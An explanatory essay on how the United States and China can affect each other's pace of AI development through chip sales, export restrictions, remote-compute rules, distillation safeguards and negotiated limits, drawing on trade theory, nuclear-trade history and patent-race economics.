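# Markets, Export Restrictions and Negotiated Limits as Ways to Change a Rival State's AI Pace

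## What the pace of AI development is and what can change it

The pace of AI development is the speed at which a country's developers build AI systems with new capabilities, such as writing long programs without help or finding flaws in software. It became a point of rivalry between the United States and China in the early 2020s, when American companies took the lead in large language models and Washington began to restrict sales to China of the chips they need. Each government has reasons to worry about the other's progress. American officials cite cyber-attacks and military uses, while Chinese officials want an AI industry that no foreign supplier can cut off.

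A state worried about a rival's AI development may want the rival's developers to slow down, or at least to change how they release their systems, for example by testing them more first. It can use commerce, by selling to the rival, outcompeting it, or setting conditions for entry to a market. It can impose an export restriction, which is a legal ban or licence requirement on supplying chips, equipment or computing power to a foreign party. Or it can seek a negotiated limit, a restraint that each state accepts on condition that the other does too. Whether commerce is enough without law or a treaty depends largely on what "slow down" means and which of the things a developer needs are affected by the measure.

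The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time. The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, the follower is the one behind it, and the lag is how long the follower takes to match a capability the leader has reached. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee in April that the best Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gave estimates of up to nine months. American government documents have recently begun to use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people still write AI.

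### The Chinese developers

Five Chinese companies come up most often. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models and designs AI chips through a subsidiary. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up led by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, became famous in early 2025 for a model that rivalled Silicon Valley's at a fraction of the cost. Beijing-based Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and trains them largely on chips it rents abroad. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and has worked with Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, on systems to train them. ByteDance is the company behind TikTok. In March 2026, it and Alibaba were planning to order Huawei's new AI chip, according to a Reuters report that Chan cites.

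These five are only part of the field. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Baidu, Tencent and Z.ai all released new models within about a week in November 2026, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A measure that stops one company may therefore do little to slow the country's pace, unless the others depend on the same input.

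### Pace, release and use

Slowing a rival's AI can mean at least four things. Pace, as defined above, refers only to capability, meaning what a country's best systems can do this year that they could not do last year.

Release dates can give a misleading picture of a developer's pace, because a developer may hold back a finished model for months or release small updates while its larger project is stalled. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, according to anonymous sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. That same month it released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an older and much smaller model. A count of releases would not have shown the delay. It is harder to say whether Z.ai's pace had dropped, since the company claims that a new design lets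 the smaller model match models three or four times its size.

The manner of release covers how much testing a developer does first and what it then hands over. The main choice is between closed and open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run the model on their own machines, study it and modify it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers send it questions. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison is a little generous to open weights because, as Edelman goes on to say, many developers publish the weights but keep the training data to themselves. The choice matters to a worried government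 because a developer cannot take back weights that others have already copied.

The spread of use is how widely people and companies use AI. A country's models can spread widely even when they are less capable than a rival's. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while trailing them on nearly every measure of performance. The chip shortage may be one cause. Chinese developers had to learn to get more out of less computing power, and the resulting models are cheap to run, which is what many customers want. A restriction that slows the pace of a rival's AI development could therefore help its models spread.

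A company can change how it releases its models without slowing their development, and Alibaba provides a small example. In August 2026 it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top line to be open. Three months later it released a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, by monthly subscription only, without publishing the weights or saying whether it would do so later, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* on the Korean news site OhmyNews. New models kept arriving, and selling access by subscription does not slow the engineers who build them. A government worried about open Chinese weights might be satisfied with this decision, but it would not reassure a government worried about what the models can do.

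### What a frontier model needs

Developers train a large language model in two stages. Pretraining gives it basic abilities from an enormous body of text, and post-training refines how it performs particular tasks. Both stages use processing power, called compute, as does every answer the finished model gives. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

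Chinese developers get their AI chips from several sources, all with drawbacks. They use Nvidia chips already in the country, some of which were smuggled in. They also buy Chinese chips, which took about 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, with Huawei accounting for half of that share. Before 2023, Nvidia had held 90% or more of the market. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's, and Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring many together, which uses more electricity. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. Alibaba has told investors that it is training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design, but no outsider has confirmed this.

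China's bottleneck is chip manufacturing. Making the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and ASML is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines and expose each layer several times, so more chips fail and each working chip costs more.

Chinese developers can also rent remote access to chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country, without importing them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this practice grew once Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for large arrangements of this kind. Chinese developers vary greatly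 in how much they depend on overseas centres. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), names Moonshot and Alibaba as the heavier users, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

China has an advantage in electric power. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and added over 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, while American data centres face long waits to connect to the grid. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, thinks people overstate this advantage. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and AI developers cannot use power without chips. Cheap electricity lets them run less efficient chips, which eases the chip shortage somewhat, but she thinks the supply of advanced chips and memory still sets the limit.

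Chinese AI companies have less money than China's reputation for state spending suggests. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. By Chan's count, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. But Chinese start-ups have begun to raise large sums. DeepSeek was close to having raised 150 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) within six months, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*, and Moonshot closed a round that valued it at $50 billion.

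China educates a large share of the world's AI researchers, but most of those who go abroad stay there. A few well-known ones have returned, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. She estimates that leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Access to compute also affects where researchers choose to work, since they prefer places where they can try out their ideas.

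China does not appear to have the data advantage in language models that is commonly assumed. Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, and much of what Chinese people write is in apps such as WeChat that outside collectors cannot access. Developers in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet data, which is mostly Western. Post-training needs specialised material, such as worked solutions to hard problems, and Qian describes the Chinese industry that produces it as young.

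The remaining factor is knowledge of other people's methods. Spillover is the progress a follower gains from the leader's work through papers, products, staff or distillation. Many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one, is more direct. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. Chan takes the campaigns seriously but doubts that they explain all of the Chinese developers' progress, because these developers also publish methods that American researchers recognise as new. Chinese companies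 also learn from one another; Z.ai, for instance, has adopted a DeepSeek technique for processing long texts at lower cost.

A foreign government can influence some of these inputs much more than others. It can do almost nothing about Chinese electricity, and it can affect Chinese money only indirectly, through competition for customers and investors. Chips, the machines that make them, remote access and distillation all involve foreign companies at some point, and most of the American measures target that involvement.

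### What the Chinese state directs

Beijing shapes much of the environment in which AI developers work but, as far as outsiders can see, directs less of what they do internally. Its national plans, from the AI development plan of 2017 to the recent "AI Plus" initiative, mostly promote the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. In Chan's reading, Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do any mental work a human can. The state is far more forceful about chips. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" against foreign restrictions, public money supports makers of chipmaking equipment, and Huawei coordinates a network of factories and suppliers.

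The developers set many of their own aims. Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek would keep its models open and pursue artificial general intelligence, which Chan says is not the government's goal. Much of DeepSeek's new money comes from companies such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL. OhmyNews reports that Alibaba turned to subscriptions to tie customers to its other products, which is an ordinary business motive. Stanford HAI found that government support played a substantial role in the rise of Chinese open-weight models but was not the only cause. That fits the evidence better than the Brookings page's summary of Chinese AI innovation as driven by state policy planning, which seems too strong. Officials may, however, steer companies in ways that leave no public trace.

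### The levers

| Lever | Who acts | Input or incentive | Must the rival consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips to the rival | Chipmakers, with their government's permission | Compute; the rival's incentive to make its own chips | No agreement needed, but the rival must let its companies buy |
| Changing speed at the frontier | The leader's developers | The follower's sales, its incentive to hurry, and spillover | No |
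| Market-entry rules and customers' demands | Governments and buyers in the market concerned | Access to customers; manner of release | No, though a developer can stay away |
| Export restriction | The leader's government and other supplier countries | Chips, chipmaking equipment, remote access | No |
| Safeguards against distillation | The leader's developers | Training data and spillover | No |
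| Cheap open-weight models | The follower's developers | The leader's sales, and so its money | No |
| Negotiated limit | Both governments | Any input, or capability and release directly | Yes |

China also has ways to influence the pace of American AI development, and one is to offer cheap open-weight models. Edelman reports that American companies have privately told him they are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them anyway because they cost 5% as much as American ones. If enough customers did the same, American developers would have less to spend on data centres. There is little sign of this so far. Chan notes that American developers, whose models are closed, earn far more from direct use than Chinese developers do. China's chipmaking serves as a defence, since each chip that Huawei can supply weakens an American threat to withhold one.

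The table's rows overlap because governments shape markets. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States, so a regulator caps the volume of these commercial sales. The rental trade in South-East Asia also depended heavily on the law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls that BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity is not exporting to its user, and businesses built data centres to make use of this gap. When BIS (2026) announced the new rule on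 remote access in November, it said the purpose was to prevent this kind of circumvention.

Companies also restrict one another, sometimes beyond what the law requires. No law required Anthropic and OpenAI to block suspected distillation, but sources told The Business Times that those safeguards had already slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot before the November rule could have had much effect. That rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Nvidia went further and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to all four countries, according to the Financial Times.

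## The case for selling chips to the rival

Selling chips to a rival gives it more compute as soon as the chips arrive, so any slowing effect has to come later. Advocates expect that Chinese developers who can buy good American chips will build their systems around them. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would then lose customers, American companies would earn more money for research, and Washington would have something to withhold in a future dispute. Only some of these effects bear on China's pace, and many advocates value American market share for its own sake.

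The US government tried a version of this policy by letting Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet American rules, and then the H200, a stronger but ageing chip. The Chinese government held back most H200 imports, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

### What the advocates expect

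Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the fullest public case for selling chips to China. He told an interviewer that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it is "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology", as Fortune (2025) reported. His argument was about software as much as chips. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, its programming system, and moving a large project to another maker's chips is slow and expensive. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that he feared a world in which Chinese open-weight models ran best on Huawei chips. Because people download those models everywhere, buyers in India, Africa and the Middle East would then have a reason to choose Huawei's hardware too.

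In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Quartz. The stack is the chips and the software that runs on them. On the same day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that H20 sales would make it harder for Huawei to win a larger share of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

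Sales bring a chipmaker money and also help it improve its products. Each production run helps its engineers find out why chips fail, and outside developers find faults in its software. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips enlarges Huawei's market, which leads Huawei to invest more. It recommends selling China capable chips but withholding the best ones. Huawei also has a large base of phones and other devices in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, which could help it sell data-centre chips there once those chips are nearly as good as American ones.

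The advocates disagree about whether to keep the restrictions on chipmaking machines. Triolo's essay for the Asia Society, *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues for relaxing these too, because every Chinese factory that cannot buy foreign tools gives Chinese toolmakers a place to practise. But Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that a policy meant to hold Huawei back would logically keep the restrictions, since Huawei needs the machines to expand its output.

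Another problem with trying to deprive Huawei of customers is that in a shortage it can sell every chip its factories produce, so an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's total without reducing Huawei's sales. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier. That price suggests a severe shortage of good chips. Imports would probably take many customers from Huawei only once supply had caught up with demand.

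The claim that chip sales to China fund American research looks weak at recent sales volumes. Ron Wright, co-founder of an AI business coalition, argues in the Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that losing large foreign markets shrinks the capital behind American innovation. Yet Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, and its profit had more than doubled in a year to $65.3 billion. An open Chinese market would be worth much more. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. Even so, Nvidia seems unlikely to cut research for lack of Chinese customers when its profits are so large, though smaller suppliers may be more exposed.

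Patel doubted that sales would tie Chinese developers to American technology. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and strong Chinese competitors emerged anyway. American AI developers already run their models on chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. Huang answered that changing chips is harder than changing cars, citing x86 and ARM, two older processor designs that are very hard to replace. This is a fair point about ordinary customers, but Huawei has an unusual amount of help. Rhodium Group describes Huawei's reported work on software that would let CUDA programs run on Huawei chips. Huawei did something similar with phones, keeping its operating system compatible with Android apps until it was ready to launch a fully independent version.

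Patel also asked how Huang could say both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it were free to compete and that China would manage just as well without Nvidia. Huang replied that when the better chip is gone, customers take the only one available. That explains why Huawei gains from a ban, but not why Chinese developers would be no worse off with the inferior chip. When Patel pressed him, Huang granted that "of course we're going to send them compute", but he thought the benefits to American industry were worth it.

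### Trade as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe to describe two ways that trade makes a country more powerful. The country obtains goods that strengthen it, which he called the supply effect, and its partner comes to need the trade, which he called the influence effect. The country can then put pressure on its partner by threatening to stop trading. This influence is greater the more the partner gains from the trade and the harder the trade is to replace.

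A chip sale gives China the supply effect immediately, and it gives the United States the influence effect if China lacks a good substitute. But both effects depend on how useful the chip is. If it is too weak to help train a strong model, Beijing can do without it, and threatening to withhold it gives Washington little influence. Lutnick said in the same interview that China would get only America's "fourth best" chip. Selling only that chip limits both the help to Chinese developers and American influence.

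Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated this idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that finance, data and other modern networks run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Nvidia's chips and software are such a hub. Triolo reports that supporters of H200 sales hoped to preserve American insight into China's AI industry, so they wanted the panopticon effect as well as the chokepoint effect. Farrell and Newman expected states that feared exclusion to look for ways around the hubs.

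Expectations about future trade also affect how a dependent state behaves. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that a state which relies on trade has good reason to keep the peace while it expects the trade to continue. If it expects a cut-off, the same reliance gives it a reason to act early. His cases include Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil. Copeland was explaining war, but a chip buyer that expects a cut-off responds much more mildly, by stocking up while it can and paying for a replacement.

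Chinese behaviour so far fits this better than it fits the addiction theory. Hsu says in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that Chinese companies have learned from repeated rounds of controls how abruptly American supply can end. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that China intensified its move away from foreign chips after its leaders took Lutnick's remark as an insult. By December 2025 Sacks himself acknowledged the problem. According to Asianet Newsable, he told an interviewer that taking market share from Huawei had been part of the calculation but that Beijing "has figured that out".

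Rhodium Group identifies another incentive that works against the seller. Under what it calls a sliding scale, Washington allows the sale of better American chips as Chinese ones improve. Each advance by Huawei then gives China a better domestic chip and access to a better American one, so Beijing has reason to support Huawei even if it intends to keep buying from Nvidia.

China has also used American dependence on its exports as leverage. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which go into cars and missile guidance systems. Rhodium Group reads the American decision three months later to allow H20 sales as partly an implicit admission that this pressure worked. But a threat to withhold goods also gives the buyer a strong reason to become less dependent on the seller, so China's leverage may weaken over time. Triolo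 expects the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars over many years to replace some of the Chinese supply.

### Who gains more

Even if both countries profit from a chip sale, the seller may regret it if the rival profits more. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the realist school in international relations, wrote in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states ask of any deal, "Who will gain more?" Joseph Grieco (1988) expressed the idea as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*:

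U = V − k(W − V)

A state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds a gap in the partner's favour. Suppose a sale is worth 1 to the United States and 3 to China. If k is 0.2, the United States values the deal at 0.6 and should sell. If k is 1, it values the deal at −1 and should refuse. People who agree about what each side would gain can therefore disagree about whether to sell.

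Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains is strongest between two states and fades as the number of states rises. In a larger group, a state that turns down a profitable deal with one rival may fall behind all the others. This argument gives only limited support for selling chips to the rival, because the AI frontier is close to a contest between two countries. It applies better to third-country markets, where many governments are choosing between suppliers.

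Robert Powell gives a more helpful answer in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, states care only about how well off they end up. A rival's larger gain matters if the rival can later use it to attack with acceptable losses, and it stops mattering when the losses from using force would outweigh the benefits. On this view, k depends on the military situation. The United States therefore needs to know whether China could use extra compute against it with little loss to itself.

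Patel gave Huang an example of how it might. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers, and was withholding it from the public while companies repaired their software. Patel argued that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Americans would not have had that time to make repairs, and that more chips would let an attacker run far more copies. Huang answered that Mythos had needed only a fairly ordinary amount of computing, which China already had, and that talks between the two countries were the way to prevent misuse. Patel replied that he had no threshold in mind, because each additional chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. Patel's argument is stronger, because Huang's answer would justify extra sales only if China already had as much compute as it could use, and the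 prices for H200 servers suggest that it doesn't.

Huang's wider view was that being first hardly matters. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, quotes him asking CNN in 2025, "Does it really matter who gets there first?" Someone who thinks it doesn't can set k close to zero and sell. Sacks's position is harder to defend because he treats the lead as important. In June 2026, after leaving his White House post, he warned that overregulation could cost the United States a lead of only six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If the lead is that small and that important, selling chips to the rival also puts it at risk. His defence is that the chips on sale are older, though the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that even the H20 was well ahead of anything Huawei could then make.

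### An invented example: two paths for the rival's chips

The trade-off over time is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the rival makes 100 units of chips in the first year without sales, and its output grows by 60% a year. With sales, its chipmakers have fewer customers, so output grows by only 40% a year, but the rival also imports 80 units a year.

| Year | New chips, no sales | New chips, with sales | Running total, no sales | Running total, with sales |
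|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 160 | 220 | 260 | 400 |
| 3 | 256 | 276 | 516 | 676 |
| 4 | 410 | 354 | 926 | 1,030 |
| 5 | 655 | 464 | 1,581 | 1,495 |

Sales give the rival more new chips than it would otherwise get in each of the first three years, and fewer from the fourth. Chips last for several years, so what its developers can use depends more on the running total, which falls below the total without sales only in year 5. Sales therefore help the rival if AI becomes decisive in year 2 or 3, but hold it back if the decisive period comes in year 8.

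The result depends heavily on how much imports slow the rival's chipmakers. If their growth falls only to 50%, the running total stays ahead until year 6. If it does not fall, because the government keeps paying for factories or domestic chips sell out anyway, the rival gains 80 units a year for as long as sales last.

The seller could also use the dependence it has created. If it stopped all sales after year 3, the rival would have only its own 274 units in year 4, a third fewer than the 410 it would have made had it never imported. Even if growth then returned to 60%, the rival's running total in year 5 would be 192 units below the path without sales, compared with 86 if imports had continued. This is the strongest form of the dependence argument, and it works only if the rival failed to prepare for the cut-off.

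The case for sales in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) also explicitly depends on timing. The commentary concedes that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work, were close and required the best chips. It favoured sales because AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau in February 2026. Mythos Preview appeared about two months later, so that judgement now looks wrong, although the conditional argument still stands. When Patel suggested that the next few years were the critical ones, Huang replied that in that case the world's models had to be built on American technology during those years. That would help American chipmakers, but it would not stop a Chinese model from attacking American software.

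### The precedent of civilian nuclear trade

Governments have tried before to discourage other countries from developing a dangerous capability by selling them a safer product. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 3–5% uranium-235. A plant that produces this fuel can also enrich uranium to around 90%, for use in a bomb. After President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953, the United States sold reactors and fuel abroad. American officials came to hope that a reliable supply would leave other countries with no need for their own enrichment plants.

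The policy worked best while buyers trusted the supplier. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders for enrichment because its plants were fully booked. European enrichment companies gained from the resulting doubts about American supply, and a year later West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear technology, including enrichment. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States later cut off fuel for India's Tarapur power station under a 1978 law, and France took over the supply. Iran held a stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but received no fuel from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have cited this as a reason to enrich at home.

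This approach has had successes too. The United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and buys its fuel abroad. To make promises of supply more credible, the International Atomic Energy Agency set up a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. Nobody has offered Chinese chip buyers a comparable guarantee, and Washington could hardly do so without giving up the influence the sales are supposed to create.

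Studies disagree on whether peaceful nuclear trade encourages weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) found that countries which received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats, because the help gave them trained people and equipment that made a bomb seem achievable. Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that a civilian programme also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Advocates of chip sales hope for something like the effects Miller describes. Their critics fear a result closer to Fuhrmann's, particularly since China and the United States regard each other as military threats.

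Eliza Gheorghe argued in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that when many suppliers compete and no cartel restrains them, buyers can play them off against one another and nuclear technology spreads more easily. The United States is in a stronger position to restrain suppliers of chips than it was with uranium after 1974, because the best AI chips come from a few companies within reach of American law. But China's main alternative supplier is Huawei, a Chinese company that Washington cannot ask to join a cartel against its own country.

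Patel likened compute to enriched uranium when he spoke to Huang. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said that China could make chips for itself. That ability weakens the case for a ban, but it weakens the dependence argument just as much. The comparison has other faults. Reactor fuel cannot go straight into a bomb, and inspectors can account for it, whereas the same chip can serve a hospital and later help train a cyber-weapon. Most of the countries that bought American fuel were allies or smaller powers, and the United States did not try to make the Soviet Union dependent on it. A power station typically replaces part of its fuel every year or two, so an embargo soon starts to hurt, but a data centre full of Nvidia chips can keep working for years after the last delivery.

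## How a follower responds to the leader's speed

A leader can also try to change its rival's pace by changing its own. It can speed up, hoping that the rival will give up or fall too far behind to matter, or slow down, hoping that the rival will slow down too. Whether either policy works depends on how a follower's speed changes when the leader's does.

Going faster has had more support in Washington. Alexandr Wang, then head of the training-data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025 and bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the next day with the message "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks, who thought the American lead was so small that "every month counts". The best-known call to slow down came in September 2026 from Dario Amodei,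 Anthropic's chief executive.

### When a follower gives up

Economists have studied this question through patent races, in which companies spend money on research and only the first to finish gets the patent. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can decide such a race. If each company can see the other's progress, the leader speeds up whenever the follower does and stays ahead. The follower would spend its money for nothing, so it drops out at the start, and the leader can then work at a comfortable pace. The follower has reason to stay only if it might overtake the leader, perhaps through a breakthrough or a burst of work that the leader notices too late.

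In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers added uncertainty about how long each stage of research will take. They found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that patenting by British companies rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Their explanation was that companies level with each other innovate to escape the competition, whereas a company that is behind in a fiercely competitive industry would earn too little from catching up.

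The rival speeds up when the lead is small and stops only when it is large, so a leader that hopes to outrun its rival may first have to get through a period in which its own efforts speed the rival up.

The follower's decision to stay in the race depends on whether its expected winnings exceed its costs. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100 and the follower must spend 20 to stay in. With a 50% chance of winning, the follower can expect to win 50, or 30 after costs, so it stays. If the leader pulls ahead and the follower's chance drops to 10%, it can expect to lose 10 after costs, so it quits.

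| Chance of winning | Value of second place | Government subsidy | Expected result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +30 | Stays |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −10 | Quits |
| 10% | 30 | 0 | +17 | Stays |
| 10% | 0 | 15 | +5 | Stays |

If second place is worth 30, the follower stays in the race even with a 10% chance of winning, because second place alone is worth more than the cost of taking part. No lead would be large enough to make it quit. Similarly, if a government subsidy covers 15 of the 20 it costs to take part, the follower stays until its chance of winning drops below 5%.

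The follower's response also depends on how much it values winning. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* quotes Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." If Beijing believed this, it might value the prize at 1,000 rather than 100, and then a 10% chance of winning would be well worth 20. People often want to outrun China because they see AI as a winner-takes-all contest, but that idea also makes China less likely to give up.

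Second place in AI seems to be worth something. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Customers also switch easily. The most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. But second place pays far less than first. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's.

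The Chinese state may value second place more than the companies do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow." He says China accepts a lag of a year or two in models and hopes to win by putting AI to use sooner than the United States does. A government with that plan would have little reason to quit if the American lead grew by a few months.

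### Companies that quit and a state that changed course

Some Chinese companies have stopped competing to build the most advanced models, including two that had been among the country's most promising AI start-ups. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models around the start of 2025 and turned to business software that runs on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's. Baichuan, led by the search-engine entrepreneur Wang Xiaochuan, narrowed its work to medicine and built a medical model on one of Alibaba's.

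China kept up its pace without the two companies. Its best models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. American speed was probably not the main reason the two companies quit. DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away strong models, which left smaller Chinese companies little reason to pay to develop their own. The race models predict this kind of discouragement, but here much of it came from other Chinese companies, whose progress kept the country in the race.

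More companies could quit. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A wider American lead could frighten off their investors. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other businesses to pay for AI, and are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. China as a whole would give up only if these three also quit and the state allowed it.

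The Soviet Union is a better test of how a state responds. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles that would rely partly on weapons in space. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) uses Soviet documents to examine the popular claim that SDI helped end the Cold War by drawing Moscow into a technological race it could not afford. Podvig found that Soviet weapons designers used the alarm over SDI to win support for their projects, many of which already existed. But the Soviet Union soon found ways to avoid matching the American programme, concentrating on missiles that could get through a shield and on weapons against satellites. He concluded that SDI did not persuade Moscow to stop developing missiles, and that it made arms-control talks harder.

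In the race to the Moon, by contrast, the Soviet Union abandoned its plan to land cosmonauts after the American landing in 1969 and four failed launches of its own rocket, and concentrated on space stations. Landing second was worth very little, while a missile that could get past an American shield was useful no matter who had the better technology. AI is closer to the missile case, because a model six months behind the best can still run a factory or find flaws in software.

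### Progress that the follower borrows

In most patent-race models, each company progresses only through its own work. Chinese developers also benefit from spillovers, which ChinaTalk compares to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. Aghion and colleagues assume a strong form of spillover in their theory. Whenever the leader takes a new step, the follower automatically copies the previous one, so the gap never grows beyond one step.

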